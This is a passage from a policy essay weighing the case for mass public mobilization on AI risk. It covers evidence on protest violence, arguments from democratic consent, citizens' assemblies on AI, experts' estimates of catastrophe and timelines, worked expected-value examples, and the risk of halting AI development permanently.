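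Altman connected the attack with an "incendiary article" about him, an unflattering New Yorker investigation that he said he had at first brushed aside. He also published a photograph of his one-year-old son in the hope of discouraging another attacker. His remark about the article shows how hard it is to decide which language is dangerous. Calls for arson are clearly dangerous, but a rule that also discouraged reporters from investigating a powerful executive would protect him from legitimate criticism.

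### What violence does to a cause

Some of the best evidence comes from the American civil rights era. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. These protests were especially effective when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, because the news then focused on civil rights. When protesters started the violence, journalists and politicians talked more about crime and public order.

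Wasow used rainfall to isolate the effect of violence on voting. Riots broke out in more than 100 cities after Martin Luther King was murdered in April 1968, but rain kept people indoors, so wetter places had less violence for reasons unrelated to their politics. By comparing them with drier places, he estimated that violent protest moved the white vote toward the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, and probably decided that year's presidential election in Richard Nixon's favour. The range is wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

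Two other studies, however, suggest that the public can sometimes read a riot as a sign of a real grievance. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) found that Los Angeles voters became more supportive of spending on public schools after the city's 1992 riot. Shuman and colleagues (2022) studied the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, which were overwhelmingly peaceful, and found that violence at some of them was associated with more support for the movement's policies among conservatives living in fairly liberal areas.

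All three studies concern crowds protesting over racial injustice, so they are weak evidence about one person attacking an executive at home. A riot by thousands of people may persuade voters that a problem is widespread, but a lone attacker represents nobody else, so the public has less reason to learn anything about the cause from the attack. The experiments on radical protest are somewhat more relevant, since several of them found that violent groups lose support themselves.

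The attacks of April 2026 did not visibly weaken the movement against data centers, which won nearly all of its local votes seven months later. Violence could damage safety groups more, because few outsiders know them and some officials already distrust them. After a firebombing, officials who meet with these groups may ask about security before they discuss AI.

Violence and intimidation have sometimes achieved an immediate aim. Animal rights extremists drove some researchers out of their field, and *Beyond Misuse* cites research showing that English farm workers who broke threshing machines in 1830 delayed the machines' spread in the counties affected. But the authorities executed some of those workers and transported hundreds to Australia. Intimidation also deters only the people it reaches. Attacks on AI developers would make them less willing to accept the inspections that a pause in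 development would require.

Violence also gives governments a reason to restrict peaceful opponents. The Debrief links the warnings about anti-technology extremism to the US government's changing definition of domestic terrorism. *Beyond Misuse* and CSIS both caution against treating criticism of AI as a sign of extremism. If police watch or arrest people for lawful protest, more protesters may conclude that lawful protest is useless. Research links that belief to violence more consistently than any other.

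### How movements try to prevent violence

Successful nonviolent movements have usually given their members training as well as rules. Before the lunch counter sit-ins in Nashville in 1960, James Lawson ran workshops in which students practised staying calm while others insulted and shoved them. Volunteers in the 1963 Birmingham campaign signed a pledge to avoid violence in speech as well as action. The Clamshell Alliance, which occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977, required training and organized participants into small groups whose members knew one another.

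PauseAI's ban on illegal action and its code of conduct give it some of the same protection. These rules are easiest to enforce at a protest or a chapter meeting and much weaker in an open chat server, where someone can post under a false name for two years without meeting another member. Small local groups can more easily notice when a person becomes isolated or starts talking about violence.

They may also notice that someone is ill. Moreno-Gama's parents say he had recently developed mental health problems and that they had been trying to get him treatment. Campaigners who tell people that everyone they love may soon die should expect some listeners to be distressed, and should know how to direct them to help, whether or not they pose any danger to others.

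Campaigners can also warn of extinction without claiming that politics has failed. It helps to give people a specific, realistic task, such as calling a representative about a bill or attending a hearing. Sherman similarly says that persuading people they can make a difference matters more than persuading them that superintelligence is bad.

CSIS recommends protecting vulnerable people and sites while preserving political channels for opponents of AI. Local officials, for example, could provide security for a councilman who receives threats and let residents speak at the next hearing without arresting them for breaking minor rules.

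## Democratic legitimacy as a reason to mobilize the public

Some advocates of mobilization argue that people who could die because of a decision about frontier AI are entitled to a say in it, so it is right to inform and organize them even if the resulting policy is imperfect. Similarly, most people would say that residents have a right to speak at a hearing, whether or not speaking makes them less likely to turn to violence. Someone who accepts this argument can support mobilization without first showing that it slows frontier development.

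### The argument from consent

In a comment on Leicht's essay against building a movement, John Sherman of the AI Risk Network bluntly asked whether "the anointed deciders of my children's fate" were upset that he was rallying his neighbours, and said that who gets to know and talk about the risk was "not for some small group in SF to decide." *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes a similar argument more calmly: "Decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room." The essay notes that companies currently make up most of those present. AI firms and their allies have held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings in the UK and outnumbered every other voice by 8.7 to 1. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses companies that praise democracy of deploying extremely dangerous technology "without the consent of the people."

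The argument is that companies building frontier AI expose everyone to a risk of death, and that people should share in deciding whether to take such a risk when others impose it on them. They can do so only if they know about the risk and can act together, so advocates think they are owed information and help organizing.

The argument works better as a claim about having a say in a shared decision than as one about consent, which is probably too strong a word. People can have a say and still end up on the losing side, but if everyone had to consent, anyone could veto a power station or a new road. A pause would also affect people who haven't agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a drug that AI might help to find.

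A right to speak is also different from a reason to build a movement, a distinction Leicht relied on when he answered Sherman. The public's right to a say does not oblige safety donors to pay for organizers. But both sides of the AI debate spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections, so the public was never going to form its views without outside influence. The argument from consent therefore gives safety donors no special reason to stay out.

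### Leicht's case for waiting

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht admits that he is asking to delay "a certain amount of public say." He sympathizes with people who object on democratic grounds, and writes that the concern "keeps me up, too." But he argues that elected representatives in a republic have some prerogative to look for a solution during their term, after which the public judges their record. Because policymakers are only beginning to grapple with advanced AI, he would give them until at least the 2028 presidential election to work without much public attention.

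Legislatures do most of their work without close public attention. Few voters follow the rules on food additives or bank reserves, but people rarely call those rules illegitimate for that reason. Representatives may also act on a danger before most people have heard of it, and voters might reasonably blame them if they didn't.

But judging a government on its record afterwards works best when its mistakes can be corrected. Voters can throw out a government that mishandled a recession, but they can't do much about one that allowed a catastrophe. Leicht could reply that a bad safety law or a botched treaty might be just as hard to undo. That may be true, but the reply rests on a prediction about results rather than on the rights of representatives.

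This defence fits less well with his advice that industry and safety groups spend money to keep politicians on other subjects. A representative is entitled to take up AI early, but if donors have paid to keep AI out of her campaign, voters will know less about what she did and be less able to judge it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did, while organized interests had a substantial effect. The essay suggests that this describes politics when few people are watching, in line with Culpepper's research on business lobbying. If so, a quiet period mostly leaves decisions to whoever is already organized.

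### Whether polls and anger count as judgment

Another objection is that public hostility to AI is not a considered opinion. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may have thought about it for only a few seconds. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what people would think if they had more time and information. Researchers poll a random, representative sample, then poll the same people again after they have read balanced material, discussed the issue in small groups and questioned experts who disagree. *DeliberationBench* (2026) summarizes studies in which the average opinion often changed substantially and participants became measurably better informed. Participants' views also sometimes moved closer together on complicated policy questions that divide the parties.

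People might answer a poll about AI differently after a weekend of discussion, which is a problem for anyone who treats a poll as a mandate for a pause. That possibility is a weaker reason to keep quiet about the subject, since people who know little about AI won't learn more if nobody talks to them about it. Democracies also don't normally require voters to show that they have thought carefully. People who are angry about taxes or immigration still have a say on those issues, and the same should apply to AI.

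Deliberation has its own weakness, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a tension between scale and quality. A citizens' jury can discuss a problem in depth but involves few people, while a referendum or public consultation involves many people who may have discussed it very little.

### What assemblies and deliberative polls have concluded

The most thorough public record of ordinary people deliberating about AI in general comes from French-speaking Switzerland. Organizers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. They received 734 survey responses and chose 40 of the 177 people who were willing to take part over two weekends in November 2025. The participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, picked five issues themselves and drafted proposals on each, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial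 intelligence* (2026).

The participants' 20 proposals included a federal AI office, steady funding for AI research, an independent audit body, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. None would pause or limit the training of larger models. The participants did write that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics," and they wanted to limit AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. But in an exit survey they reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than they had started with.

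That result counts against some advocates' assumption that people will want to stop frontier AI once they understand it, but it is not decisive. Forty people who volunteered for four days of discussion are a small and slightly unusual group. The main expert came from the center that organized and helped pay for the event, although participants rated the organizers as highly neutral. In the earlier survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but the assembly's five issues did not include this concern.

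Other panels have reached similar conclusions on narrower questions. In Ireland, a 24-person jury considered AI in healthcare during the last months of 2024. They asked for strong legislation and also called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland," according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI* describes two forums with 1,500 people from six countries, who were open to various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed.

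In November 2025, 503 Americans and Indians deliberated about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. It also reports that they were wary of medical and financial agents but became open to those with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. A month earlier, the lab held a deliberative poll on American AI rules, focusing on Colorado's law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. The poll had 202 participants from across the country, 52 from Colorado, and separate control groups (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*).

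None of these panels was asked the question that safety strategists care about most, whether companies should build much more capable systems at all. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies were partners in the forum on agents. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, its guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. Answers to those questions don't show whether people would accept a risk of extinction.

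### Giving assemblies a larger role

Several writers want citizens' assemblies to take up the larger question. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. They could set limits on emergency powers in advance and later review whether officials acted legitimately. This would answer part of Leicht's worry about precision, because citizens would choose the acceptable level of risk and specialists would write the rules to meet it.

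*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier 2026) proposes that a hundred randomly selected Americans train for three months and then serve two-year terms. They would choose three "constitutions," documents that set out how an AI model should behave, and companies would have to train models on one of them to qualify for certain federal contracts. The public would gain real influence over how models act but no say in whether companies build them, and a company could opt out by giving up the contracts.

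The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a more ambitious proposal in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She would begin with a worldwide consultation through chatbots, because AI companies can already reach hundreds of millions of people in a week. Online discussions between people would follow, then national assemblies, referendums where possible, and a global assembly that could change or replace the earlier results. She admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy. The companies would be consulting people about their own products, and the models that summarized the answers would have their own values, in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. The final document would carry moral weight, but no court could enforce it.

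Landemore agrees that "we owe people a say," but doesn't think fear is the way to involve them. She writes that "doomism and competitiveness anxiety are terrible organizing principles" and that people respond better to a hopeful account of what AI is for if they helped write it.

Consultation can also be a way to get people to accept a decision someone else has made. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, wants to channel public anxiety into the development of AI instead of dismissing it, and says one benefit is that this would "boost adoption." He may be right, but a process that its sponsors expect to increase adoption is a poor test of whether people want the technology.

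Safety advocates have their own reasons to be cautious about citizen assemblies. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* doubts that AI safety would come up unprompted in most assemblies outside a few countries, and warns that an early verdict might stick. It gives the example of a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s, which might have decided that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Politicians could then have cited that decision for decades.

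### People who have no vote

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, but most of the leading AI companies are in their country. If exposure to a risk gives people a say, people in Lagos or Jakarta have as strong a claim as people in Ohio. *Crossed Wires*, a column in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, asks when the rest of the world consented to AI and calls for a referendum. People not yet born also have an interest, but nobody can organize them or ask what they think.

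A movement of American voters can't claim to speak for the people in other countries who it says are also in danger. Opinion abroad may also differ, since people in China are far more excited about AI products than Americans are. But if a few officials and executives decide the matter privately, they represent even fewer of the people at risk. The objection is a reason to think national mobilization isn't enough, but it gives little reason to do without it.

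Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity and be independent of both governments and AI companies. Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, while each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and goes after the hare only when he stops trusting the others. They argue that each country would likewise prefer a shared slowdown to a race but fears that its rival will abandon the slowdown. The countries therefore need verification and a witness that all of them believe. Outside evaluators could do some of the verifying, but if AI companies hire them and set the thresholds, a rival government has little reason to trust their reports.

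The comparison holds only if both governments prefer a slowdown. A government that wants to dominate its rival, or thinks the danger is exaggerated, would take the lead even if it trusted everyone else to wait.

### Informing people and making them hostile

The argument from consent much more clearly supports telling people about the danger than stoking hostility. It holds that people should be able to judge for themselves, which requires true information, including how uncertain the risk is and what they might lose by stopping AI development. A campaign that exaggerates, or that teaches people to find AI researchers disgusting, as Geoffrey Miller proposed, may be effective, but it tries to produce a particular answer. An organizer who believes the public has a right to decide has to accept that people might hear the warning and still choose to go ahead with AI.

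The talk that Nate Soares of MIRI gave at Harvard in March 2026 was closer to informing people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how he presented the case from his book and then took part in a structured conversation covering the arguments and questions about them. He was plainly trying to persuade, but the argument from consent doesn't forbid that, just as it doesn't require candidates for office to make their opponents' case as long as the opponents are free to make it.

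Anger is harder to rule out, because it may be a reasonable reaction to accurate information. If a company's own leaders say that their product could kill everyone, people hearing this for the first time have cause to be angry. In *AI populism's warning shots*, Jasmine Sun asks whether anyone expected the public to wake up to AI and then "meekly accept what's to come." Campaigners can defend anger that follows from the facts, but the public's right to a say doesn't justify making people angry first and informing them later. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* seems to agree, and calls for informed pressure through voting and legislation rather than "a mob baying for blood."

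### Recruiting through other grievances

An organizer who fears extinction has a practical reason to campaign on other harms. In a Social Change Lab trial with 3,467 British adults, cited in the same essay, human extinction scored 14 out of 100 as a reason to act, compared with 58 for job losses and 100 for environmental harm. The author says of the campaigns against data centers, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones," and recommends beginning with harms close to home.

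Coalitions of people with different aims are normal in politics. A union and a church can support the same bill for unrelated reasons without deceiving each other. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside ControlAI and PauseAI. They all signed the same published text about keeping humans in charge, and any member of the teachers' union could find out who else had signed and what they wanted. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with extinction risk and calls for a ban on superintelligence, so the campaign's purpose is clear to anyone who joins.

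Recruiting people through their own grievances becomes dishonest when they would object if they knew the organizer's plan. A family that joins a group to fight a data center may not mind that its founder also worries about superintelligence. But they would have good reason to object if the founder turned down a deal that lowered their electricity bills because it would let construction continue. An organizer can avoid this by stating the wider aim at the start and letting members decide which offers to accept. Repeating a complaint the organizer believes is false is also dishonest. Some safety advocates think claims about data centers' water use are exaggerated, so they can't honestly put those claims on a leaflet to attract supporters. The two-part strategy that Sterri and Skjelbred considered, in which one group quietly encourages automation while another organizes the workers who lose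 their jobs, would be dishonest because those workers would object if they knew the plan.

Choosing what to mention first is a smaller matter. Sun criticizes safety advocates for ignoring their audience and says there are "multiple ways to say a true thing." A campaigner who believes the concern about chatbots and children is real can open with it and explain later why the same weakness in the technology worries her on a larger scale. The essay on extinction risk describes roughly this path, in which a parent learns why companies can't make AI companions reliably safe and then comes to understand what that means for other systems.

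But it also says that opponents of data centers are protesting AI's impact on humanity "whether they realise it or not." This is hard to reconcile with the argument from consent. Residents who say they are angry about noise and water bills have given their opinion, and an organizer who counts them as opponents of superintelligence is speaking for them without asking.

### When legitimacy and consequences conflict

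Both sides usually claim that the legitimate course is also the effective one. Sherman called keeping the public out both morally wrong and "ridiculously ineffective." Leicht accepts that the public should have a say and argues that a short delay will lead to better policy. His warning that heavy-handed rules could keep the best systems in-house is also partly a democratic argument. So neither has had to say much about what he would do if the legitimate course were not the effective one.

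Reducing risk and respecting the public's right to a say could support different choices. If companies and officials privately agreed on limits that greatly reduced the danger, and a public fight would have wrecked the agreement, Leicht's reasoning would favour taking the deal. Someone who relied only on the public's right to a say would have to object, though few people facing extinction would insist on the proper process if it led to a worse outcome. If instead a well-run global assembly heard the best arguments and voted to carry on building, a person who supports mobilization only because it reduces risk would keep looking for other ways to stop. Someone who believes in the public's right to decide could still campaign to change people's minds, but could no longer object that the public had not been consulted.

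Bans on data centers are a less extreme case. Sun's friends in the AI industry call them pointless because companies will build elsewhere. She thinks her friends are probably right about that but miss the point, since most people have no other influence over the technology and "grasp at whatever leverage they can get." A strategist who considers only catastrophic risk would call such a ban a failure if the computing power moved elsewhere. The town's voters were still entitled to decide what to build on their land, even though the vote gave them no say over frontier AI.

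An organizer can partly respect both concerns by being open about the danger and leaving the drafting to specialists. Leicht's quiet negotiators could do something similar by publishing their terms, and the risks they had agreed to accept, months before lawmakers voted. They would lose some of the calm he wants for them, and a company might reject a compromise it would have signed in private.

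## How estimates of risk, time and overshooting change the answer

Strategists who read the same polls, election results and histories can still disagree about mobilizing the public, because their positions also depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is, how soon it could come, what people would do with extra time, and how bad it would be to stop AI altogether.

### How likely a catastrophe is

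In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving gives about a 50% chance that everyone will die because of smarter-than-human AI. Irving has done safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and has been chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano warns that an AI takeover would have roughly even odds if companies built AI as fast as they could. Christiano helped invent a training technique that made ChatGPT possible and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

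Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% is much lower. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told the French newspaper Libération that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that such talk becomes very harmful once it dominates public debate (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). For someone who shares Jordan's view, a campaign about extinction does harm and no good.

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Christiano's coin-flip estimate assumes that nobody slows down, and he hopes people will do better. An AI takeover also wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, so the probability of takeover can differ from the probability of extinction. A strategist deciding whether to mobilize the public needs to know how much risk would remain without the campaign, and none of these estimates measures exactly that.

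### A worked example with invented numbers

Let p be the chance of catastrophe if safety advocates do nothing more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that quiet work, such as advising officials and negotiating with companies, would cut the risk by a tenth. Suppose also that mobilizing the public has a 30% chance of halving the risk, a 30% chance of backfiring and adding 5 percentage points, and a 40% chance of changing nothing.

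On average, mobilization cuts the risk by 0.15p − 0.015, because 30% of a half is 15% and 30% of 5 points is 1.5 points. Quiet work cuts it by 0.10p. Mobilization therefore does better only when p is above 30%. If p is 10%, mobilization doesn't change the risk on average, while quiet work cuts it by 1 point. If p is 60%, mobilization cuts it by 7.5 points and quiet work by 6.

The example so far suggests that pessimists should mobilize and optimists should not, but it assumes that a backfire adds the same 5 points of risk however dangerous AI is. If a backfire instead raises the risk by 20% of p, mobilization cuts the risk by 0.15p − 0.06p, or 0.09p, which is always less than 0.10p. The table shows the average remaining risk in each case.

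| Starting risk (p) | After quiet work | After mobilization, if a backfire adds 5 points | After mobilization, if a backfire adds 20% of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 54.0% | 52.5% | 54.6% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 82.3% | 82.3% |

The last row is different because risk can't rise above 100%. For someone who starts at 95%, a backfire can add at most 5 points, so mobilization is the better option under either assumption. With that ceiling, it is the better option from about 86% upwards, even if a backfire would otherwise add 20% of p. This is the arithmetic behind Leicht's concession that people who think doom is very likely will accept unreliable progress. It doesn't extend to someone at 60%, because a backfire could still add a lot of risk.

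A proportional backfire seems more realistic for the failures that critics of mobilization fear most. If public anger wrecked a treaty or sped up the race, it would presumably do more damage the more dangerous AI was. A fixed addition fits a backfire that creates a separate danger, such as worse relations between two nuclear powers.

If the backfire is proportional to p, the better strategy depends on how well each one works and not on p, except near the ceiling. If quiet work cut the risk by only 5% of p, perhaps because companies get their way when few people are watching, mobilization would be the better choice at every level of risk. Two strategists could therefore agree on a 60% chance of catastrophe and choose differently because one trusts private negotiation more. The example also treats the strategies as alternatives, although advocates can pursue both if one doesn't damage the other.

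### When governments weigh the risk

A strategist's estimate of the risk won't stop a training run unless governments come to share it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. In those surveys, the median estimate for extinction was often around 5%, but between 38% and 51.4% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale.

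Each state compares the harm from losing control with the benefit of winning safely. Both race if the harm seems small enough, and both pause, without needing to trust each other, if it seems large enough. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leading state may pause while the trailing state races to catch up.

Public alarm could make a government take the danger more seriously. But if only Americans are alarmed, the United States might pause while China races. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about losing control of AI, is less worried by this. He discusses a deal between the two countries in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely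 on American progress.

In the model, states become more willing to race when they are confident that superintelligence is achievable, while moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational in more cases. Campaigners therefore have a reason to be careful about what they emphasize, because saying that superintelligence is close and deadly could make losing control seem worse but also make winning seem more likely. The paper by Roussel and colleagues has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their model shows when a pause could be rational, but not how close real governments are to that point.

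### How much time is left

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AI will start improving itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 10 to 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year on the current path.

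A plan that begins to work in 2029 has a more than 50% chance of being too late by Kokotajlo's estimates, but at most a 20% chance by Erdil's. This risk counts against both government action and movement building, because officials need years to build an inspection agency or negotiate a treaty, and organizers may need years to build a movement that can hold out for its main demand.

If time is short, blunt rules have an advantage because legislators can write them quickly. A ban on larger training runs takes less drafting than a licensing system with exemptions and thresholds for different models. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said in November that Congress should pause advanced AI development and could not wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But a simple bill may still take a long time to pass, and the delays from local data center bans would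 mostly begin in 2028.

Short timelines can also favour private persuasion. Irving told Tom Reed that fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, could slow AI down if they agreed to. Persuading them would be faster than building a mass movement. But Irving also said that none of the company heads wants to hear the case for slowing down unilaterally. Public pressure might change that, although if timelines are short, only pressure that already exists would come in time.

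Campaigners also take a risk when they tell the public how little time is left. In November 2026, many people shortened their forecasts after METR reported on how much AI was speeding up AI research. In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought some had shortened them too much. He told readers to be ready for drastic change in 2027 but also for a mostly normal 2029. If 2027 passes quietly, he expects opponents to say that everyone who gave a warning has been discredited.

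He is right that a one-in-three forecast isn't proved wrong when the event doesn't happen. But probabilities are hard to fit into a slogan, and supporters who joined because they expected disaster within a year may leave when it doesn't come. A negotiator who gave the same forecast privately could revise it with less embarrassment.

### What a delay would be for

Delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time well or if the world becomes safer in the meantime. Christiano wants to slow AI development now, until companies and governments have the security, oversight and risk management they need to stop later, when stopping matters most. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. Researchers spend a decade working out how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want, and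 governments spread control of the technology more widely.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom offers a way to calculate how long a delay is worth, counting only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting may allow a safer operation, but the patient could die first. Similarly, during a delay, safety research may make superintelligence less dangerous, but people who might have benefited from its medical discoveries will die of age and disease.

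He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which at a constant death rate means that about 2.5% die each year. A rough calculation on that basis shows how much the value of waiting depends on the starting risk:

| Chance of catastrophe now | Yearly cut in that chance needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 5% | almost half |
| 20% | about a tenth |
| 50% | about a fortieth |

Someone who puts the risk at 50% should therefore accept a delay even if safety research is slow, while someone who puts it at 5% should want a delay only if the research is extremely fast. If the research achieves nothing, waiting doesn't help either of them, unless the risk is so high that they would rather never build superintelligence.

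Public anger may delay AI development without improving how the extra time is used. If it causes a shortage of data centers, companies could still choose what to cut, and they could cut safety research. Kokotajlo suggests a rule that would make them use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. This would slow the most dangerous work and keep existing products available. Rodriguez and Cox describe the rule as one item on a longer wish list. Voters who want companies to stop replacing workers with AI might prefer to limit the products rather than the research.

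The answer also depends on when a pause should happen. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and pause briefly before using it fully. Barnett would prefer to stop before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but a few can run it afterwards, and no government could be sure that a rival had deleted every copy. If Barnett is right, Bostrom's pause would come when it is hardest to enforce, and an earlier rule could be worth more even if it were less precise.

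### The danger of stopping too much

Bostrom also worries that AI development could stop permanently. In a 2023 interview quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he said it was unlikely but possible that people would overshoot and never build AGI, which he thought would be a tragedy. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* portrayed him as fearing that his own warnings had started a stampede. His 2026 paper says that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good." In a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he told Wired, "Even more probable is that if nobody builds it, everyone dies!" (quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*).

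Bostrom means that everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else. In his simplest calculation, he assumes that superintelligence would let people keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that Bostrom has no clinical evidence that people could live for 1,400 years.

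Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. When a reader objected in a discussion of the paper that this approach was narrow, Bostrom answered that he would not argue it was the correct one. The paper shows what people alive today could lose from a permanent halt, but not whether that loss outweighs the risk to everyone who might live later.

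The main reply is that extinction, unlike a government rule, can't be reversed. Barnett likewise considers it almost impossible to reverse the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, whereas a government that refuses inspections today could accept them later. On this view, stopping AI development for five years unnecessarily would be a much smaller mistake than wrongly continuing it.

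However, repealing a rule may not revive an industry. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart if a pause scared investors away. Past restrictions give mixed evidence. The nuclear powers quickly resumed testing after their voluntary halt, but GM crops stayed rare in Europe long after the moratorium ended, so public hostility can evidently outlast a rule. But GM crops spread elsewhere, and a permanent worldwide halt to AI would therefore require much more agreement than Europe's moratorium did.

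Suppose that, in the invented example, mobilization also had a 2% chance of ending advanced AI forever, and that a strategist thought this half as bad as extinction. That would count as one extra percentage point of risk. With the fixed 5-point backfire, mobilization would then be the better choice only if p was above 50%, instead of 30%. If the strategist thought a permanent halt was as bad as extinction, the threshold would be 70%.

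Advocates can try to prevent overshooting by stating when a ban should end. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Because the ban would end only with public support, the type of campaign matters. People convinced that AI is too dangerous to build yet might change their minds when the evidence changes, whereas those convinced that it is evil might never agree to lift the ban.
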